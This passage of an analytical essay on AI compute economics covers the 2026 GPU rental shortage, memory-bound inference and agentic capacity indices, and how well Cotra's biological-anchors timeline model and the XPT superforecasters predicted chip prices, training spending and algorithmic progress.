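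Some of that sixfold rise was profit, so the cost of making computation fell by more than its price did. Even so, the calculation gives little reason to expect the 17-fold gain to repeat, because the switch to matrix circuits was a one-off and the move to shorter numbers is nearly complete.

The next generation improved more than this suggests. At 16 bits, the B200 is about 2.25 times as fast as the H100 and costs only about 18% more, a 1.9-fold gain per dollar in two years with no change in precision. The gain came mostly from more silicon per dollar and little from denser transistors, because Nvidia built the B200 from two large pieces of silicon using a refined version of the H100's manufacturing process. Adding silicon improves price-performance while silicon is a small part of the price, but the saving shrinks each time the chip grows.

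Transistor density can still rise, but manufacturers now work at a scale that Epoch AI describes as approaching individual atoms. Nearly all leading AI chips also depend on one manufacturer, TSMC. Architecture probably has the most room to improve, but much of its recent improvement has been in memory and the links between chips, and FLOP/s doesn't measure either.

### The 2026 shortage

The rental market went against the trend in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At its peak 16-bit speed, an H100 does about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A dollar therefore bought 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in October and 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in March, a fall of 28%.

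Some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, although most observers had expected rents to drop as the more cost-effective Blackwell chips arrived. Cloud companies had already booked out all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis bases these findings on monthly surveys of more than 100 buyers and sellers, which it checks against actual transactions. It has a financial interest in the market because it arranges some of those deals and sells data to investors, but its data is closer to real contract prices than advertised rates are.

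EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two other measures for later in the year. An index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour on 16 October, and the median advertised rate that week was $3.53. Neither can extend SemiAnalysis' series, because they cover different kinds of rental. But the index of completed rentals had risen 4.6% in 30 days, despite slipping 1.8% in the last week, so rents had evidently not gone back to falling by then.

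This does not mean that computation had become more expensive to produce. The H100s on the market in March 2026 were largely the same machines as in October, already built and paid for, and the extra 65 cents an hour went to their owners. Competition should push rents towards the cost of supplying new capacity in the long run, but the number of chips is nearly fixed in the short run, so the rent is whatever the last customer to get one will pay. An old chip can become more valuable even when a better one exists, if the better one is unavailable.

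Some costs did rise, mostly because of memory. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits beside the processor, is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI calls it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. The three companies that make most of it also make ordinary memory. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory to reach four and five times their level of a year earlier. Server manufacturers then raised their prices by considerably more than their costs had risen. As a result, some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres, which kept still more chips off the rental market.

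The shortage is probably temporary. High prices reward anyone who can add supply, and supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much TPU computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. An earlier shortage, in 2023 and 2024, gave way to the low rents of 2025. If Wright's law holds, the extra production should also bring costs down faster.

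The case for a lasting break rests on demand growing faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year, while rough proxies for demand, such as the amount of text Google's models process, were growing about tenfold. Those proxies mix large and small models, so the true gap is uncertain. SemiAnalysis argued that if customers get five to ten times their money back from AI tools, hardware rental prices could rise a lot before anyone cuts back. It also described a loop in which cloud companies respond to rising prices by buying more hardware early, which worsens the shortage.

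The effect on the growth rate, at least, looks more likely to be temporary than permanent. If a shortage raises prices by 38% and that increase persists, it sets progress at 49% a year back by about ten months, after which the old rate resumes. The growth rate would fall permanently only if scarcity worsened every year or production costs stopped falling. Farmer and Lafond's model supports some caution, though. In their data, shocks do not reverse themselves or occur in isolation, so a forecaster in late 2026 should start from the prices people are paying rather than those the old trend predicts.

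### Whether FLOP/s is still the right measure

A chip can only calculate with numbers that have reached its processor. A language model first processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a prompt in parallel, which keeps the chips' arithmetic circuits busy. It then generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights (the numbers set during training) from memory again, along with the stored results of processing the earlier text.

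Epoch AI calculated the minimum time Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, needs to write text on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds, and writing 1,000 tokens takes at least 0.87 seconds. When the rack serves several users at once, a single pass can produce a token for each of them.

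If every user sends an 8,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer, the rack needs about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic per user. Moving the data takes 869 milliseconds plus 0.5 per user. For 100 users, arithmetic takes 150 milliseconds and data movement takes 919. Even if the two overlap perfectly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 80% of the time, and doubling the rack's FLOP/s would not increase its output. Arithmetic becomes the limit only above roughly 870 users. These figures assume theoretical speeds. When Epoch AI fitted its model to real tests, the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.

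Software and storage can both loosen the limit. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass, which can triple the speed of text generation. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius in which eight Nvidia chips produced 3.7 times as many tokens after the testers added a shared store for earlier results. Without the store, 60% of prompt processing repeated earlier work. WEKA has an obvious interest in that result, but the chips' FLOP/s was the same in both runs.

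Memory matters most for agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps and must keep a growing amount of text in memory. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of SemiAnalysis report that agentic work now dominates the traffic of commercial AI services. With such work in mind, Jason Li of Epoch AI designed an index that compares chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work on this index, although its 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times as high. A GB300 in a linked group of 72 also has about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both chips use the same generation of silicon.

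The index makes the price trend much steeper. At $39,000 for a GB300, the price implied by Epoch's sales data, and $34,000 for an H100, a dollar spent on the GB300 buys about 2.2 times as much 8-bit speed as a dollar spent on the H100, but 22 times as much agentic capacity. Networking for the larger group would add to the cost, but not nearly enough to close that gap.

The 22-fold figure is still a poor basis for extrapolation. The index tests a 2022 chip on a 2026 workload, with models and prompts that developers have shaped around newer hardware. Part of the gain also comes from Nvidia linking 72 chips instead of eight, an increase that may not happen again on the same scale. The average gain across all chips is smaller. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth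 in the number of chips, which cancels out when one is divided by the other, leaving a 77% rise in agentic capacity per unit of 8-bit computing power.

No single number is likely to replace FLOP/s, because a system's output depends on how its owner runs it. In one test cited by Nexithon Technologies, Nvidia's newest rack produced 48,929 tokens a second for 1,536 simultaneous requests, but each user got only 32 tokens a second. With five requests, the same type of system gave each user 161 tokens a second and produced 804 in total. To account for this, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis fixes the response speed and then counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt.

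Arithmetic is usually the main constraint on training, because training processes long stretches of text in parallel, much as a model does when reading a prompt. FLOP per dollar is therefore still a sensible unit for predicting the cost of a training run, even though it has recently understated the fall in the cost of running the finished model as an agent.

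## How timeline models used the trend, and how they fared

In a 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy asked when someone could afford to train a machine as powerful as a brain. Earlier forecasters had focused on the cost of running one. TAI, or transformative AI, means AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

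### Cotra's model

For each future year, Cotra estimated the most effective compute that a single training run could use:

effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic progress since 2020

If better methods reach the same result with a tenth of the computation, each FLOP counts as ten FLOP by 2020 standards. All three factors grow exponentially at first, then level off.

Cotra then estimated how much compute a transformative model would need with 2020 methods. Nobody knows this number, so she built a probability distribution from six "anchors". Three of them assume a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power, and use scaling laws (which relate a model's size to the data it needs) to estimate the number of training examples. These three differ in their "horizon", which is how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. Horizons range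 from seconds to years, and an example that lasts a day takes 86,400 times as much compute as one that lasts a second.

The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while a person grows up. The genome anchor ties the model's size to the amount of information in human DNA. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in animal nervous systems over evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, Cotra reserved 10% of the probability in case every anchor was far too low. The chance that TAI is affordable by a given year is the share of the distribution below the effective compute available by then.

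Cotra assumed that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the largest training run would cost $1 billion, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She assumed that FLOP per dollar would then double every 2.5 years, up to a ceiling of 10²⁴, and that spending on the largest run would double about as fast until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

In a simplified version of the calculation for 2050, FLOP per dollar has grown about 1,000-fold, to 4 × 10²⁰, and spending has reached its cap of about $500 billion, assuming US GDP grows 3% a year from 2020. The largest run is therefore 2 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every three years, one FLOP in 2050 achieves as much as about 1,000 FLOP did in 2020, so the effective total is 2 × 10³⁵. Rose Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the full model gave an 8% chance that TAI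 would be affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra's own median date was 2050.

### The price input

Cotra started from the V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip until 2020, which rented for about $1 an hour. At its 16-bit peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, it performs 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. She assumed that real training achieves a third of the peak and used a round figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar for 2020. Halving the price of compute twice gives her figure for 2025.

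The 2.5-year halving time was a compromise. Between 2008 and 2018, FLOP per dollar had doubled more slowly, about every 3.5 years, and Cotra thought this probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the older, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through several changes of technology, so she did not want to extend the rate from one slow decade across most of a century.

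She also added up the improvements she could foresee over about 20 years, which *Transformative AI and Compute* lists. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. Spreading research costs over longer product runs, lower sale prices as designs stabilise, and economies of scale would each contribute a factor of 2. Together these make 144, equivalent to a doubling time of 2.8 years, so reaching the assumed rate would also require small gains from technologies she could not specify. Cotra called her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, because she had not interviewed any hardware experts.

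### How much the growth rate matters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) provides an independent set of inputs for Cotra's model. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including 80 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model but kept Cotra's distribution of compute requirements.

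| Input or result | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time of that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of compute requirement | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance TAI is affordable by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
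| Median date | 2050 | about 2090 |

The difference in halving times looks modest, but it compounds. The next table also includes the 1.7-year doubling time from Epoch AI's chip-sales data.

| Doubling time | Growth in FLOP per dollar, 2025–2050 | Year growth reaches 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 years | 27,000-fold | 2042 |
| 2.5 years | 1,000-fold | 2050 |
| 4.1 years | 69-fold | 2066 |

Spending made an even larger difference. The superforecasters' figures imply that the most expensive run of 2050 will cost about $300 million, while Cotra's cap allows about $500 billion. These amounts differ by a factor of more than 1,000, compared with 15 for growth in FLOP per dollar. Hadshar identified spending growth as the biggest cause of the 40-year difference in dates.

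The superforecasters would not have endorsed 2090. With their inputs, Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of TAI by 2070, but when the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Most of their scepticism was therefore about something other than chip prices.

### Checking the inputs

Cotra's forecast of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025 was very close to Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released that year. The general trend gives a similar figure. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1 to 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since then, which implies 3 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP by 2025.

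The price forecasts are harder to judge, because FLOP per dollar depends on how long a chip lasts and how much of its peak speed a training run achieves. The figures below are new calculations at 16-bit precision. They use the prices given in earlier sections and assume that purchased chips run continuously for three years.

| Hardware | Peak speed | Half of peak | A third of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
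| H100 rented at $1.70 an hour, October 2025 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.7 × 10¹⁸ |
| H100 bought for $34,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| B200 bought for $40,000 | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| B200 with server and electricity | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Cotra's original method assumed a rented chip running at a third of its peak. By that method, the 2025 figure was 0.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, so her forecast of 0.4 × 10¹⁸ was too low by less than a factor of two. In 2022 she decided that her starting point had been nearly ten times too low, because the A100, released just after her report, was two to three times better value than the V100, large companies paid a third to a half of the listed rent, and utilization had risen to about half of peak. Her corrected forecast for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸, was too high, at 1.4 to 3.6 times the values in the half-of-peak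 column, or somewhat less after allowing for inflation since 2020.

Her estimate of the largest run was accurate partly because she overestimated the budget but underestimated how much compute each dollar would buy. At half of peak speed, 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP cost between $150 million and $380 million in 2025, not $1 billion.

The superforecasters did worse. Their question was about a processor's retail price at release, so the peak-speed column is the appropriate comparison. An H100 gives four times their median for 2024 and nearly twice their most optimistic figure, 1.5 × 10¹⁸. In comments that Hadshar quotes, one team admitted that five of its eight forecasters had "used faulty data". Many had relied only on an outdated Wikipedia article, so most predicted prices worse than those already available. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so the superforecasters'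 $35 million forecast for 2024 was out of date when they made it.

The organisers have scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Their summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports results for AI benchmarks but not for compute prices. On four AI questions, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur.

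### Why 2050 now looks late

Scott Alexander's blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with later measurements. She was close on spending and on FLOP per dollar. But she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI estimates that they become three times as efficient each year. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of about 4 at her rate and 243 at Epoch's.

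Cotra's main evidence on algorithmic progress was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less computation than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, a halving roughly every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for TAI, since researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for a transformative model that does not exist yet. Alexander argues that the adjustment should have gone the other way, because image classification was an easy task with few improvements left to find. Even without any adjustment, a 16-month halving time means that efficiency grows by 68% a year, far less than threefold. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

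Faster growth brings the date in the simplified calculation forward by almost two decades. With algorithms improving threefold a year since 2020, a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 is equivalent to 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Alexander puts the growth of effective compute at 10.7-fold a year. At that rate, it reaches 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, the level Cotra's inputs gave for 2050, in early 2031. The final run would cost tens of billions of dollars, well within her spending limit. But it would need more than five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress since 2020, slightly more than her model allowed for any anchor.

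Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extends Cotra's approach by letting AI systems speed up research as they automate it. In its central scenario, AI could do every economic task by about 2040. In 2025, John Crox replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's, which raised the growth of effective compute from 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year and moved full automation to around 2030.

Epoch AI's numbers account for only part of this change, although Alexander presents it as the result of using them. On their own, they moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because he estimated that AI systems of 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He acknowledged that this percentage is hard to ground in data. Lowering the requirement without changing the growth rates would have brought the date to 2032, so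 the lower requirement mattered at least as much as the new growth rates.

### Hardware's share of progress

Since growth rates multiply, a fair way to divide up progress is to compare their logarithms. Training compute grows fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so better price-performance accounts for log 1.49 / log 5, or about a quarter, of the growth in training compute. With threefold annual algorithmic progress included, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and price-performance accounts for about a seventh of that growth.

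| Source of growth | Yearly multiple | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | 15% |
| Spending | 3.4 | 45% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 | 40% |

The spending figure comes from dividing 5 by 1.49, and it agrees with Epoch AI's separate estimate that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year.

This explains how Cotra's hardware inputs could be nearly right while her date was wrong by two decades. It also means that disputes over the growth rate of price-performance matter little for near-term forecasts. At current rates, effective compute grows a millionfold in five years. If growth in FLOP per dollar fell from 49% to 21% a year, the same gain would take about five months longer. If spending stopped growing, it would take nine years with FLOP per dollar growing at 49% a year, and another year and a half at 21%. Budgets cannot keep growing 3.4-fold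 a year for long, so the price trend matters more for later forecast dates.

### Three objections

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model mostly restates the assumption that Moore's law will continue, since enough decades of exponential growth make even a rerun of evolution affordable. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that Cotra's model is useful because it calculates a date from them. He added that AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law fails. His reply is convincing for dates around 2030, which depend little on cheaper chips. It is weaker for the second half of the century, where Cotra's model placed much of its probability. Without any price improvement after 2025, the largest run of 2050 would be 1,000 times smaller. Nostalgebraist also made a criticism in passing that turned out to be more important, which was that the forecast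 of algorithmic progress rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected the anchors altogether. He argued that the computation evolution used is a poor guide to what engineers will need, and that a new approach to AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that no such shift had happened by early 2026, and that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But this cancellation depends on the weights Cotra chose, and Hadshar describes the model as very sensitive to the distribution of compute requirements. A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about three years at the growth rates Cotra assumed after 2025, but by only ten months at 15-fold annual growth, so Yudkowsky's objection has less force now than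 in 2020. He was right that the date would probably come before 2050, although he expected a new paradigm to be one of the likely reasons.

Marius Hobbhahn, who had worked on Epoch AI's GPU price data, objected that Cotra used single values for the price halving time and the rate of algorithmic progress. Treating them as distributions would have widened the forecast and shown which inputs mattered most. Alexander agrees, noting that the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Fixing this would have required a wide range for algorithmic progress. Uncertainty about hardware alone would not have been enough, since chip prices drive so little of the growth.

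### Models based on task length

Some newer timeline models use measurements of what AI can do instead of brain estimates. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to begin seriously improving itself. In the December 2025 update of its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group changed its views more because it had improved the model than because of new evidence.

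Chip prices enter more directly into the work of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

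where β captures how much harder new ideas become to find and λ how much extra experiments help. When E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growth at λ/β times that rate. Time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially, so Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon halves too.

They tested one step of the argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. A single slope relating the logarithms of compute and time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the families, though the trend flattened somewhat for the largest models.

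Their forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030 and assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. Growth in compute then slows from about 2028, and AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The model leaves out that AI researchers might speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, which would shorten these delays.

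In this model, hardware's share of all progress rises from one-seventh to about a quarter if algorithmic progress depends on compute, because cheaper chips also make more experiments on algorithms affordable. In that case, a fall in price-performance growth from 49% to 21% a year would lengthen the doubling time of the time horizon from seven months to eight. The effect would grow as spending slowed, and the forecast in Whitfill and colleagues depends on the price trend holding through that slowdown.
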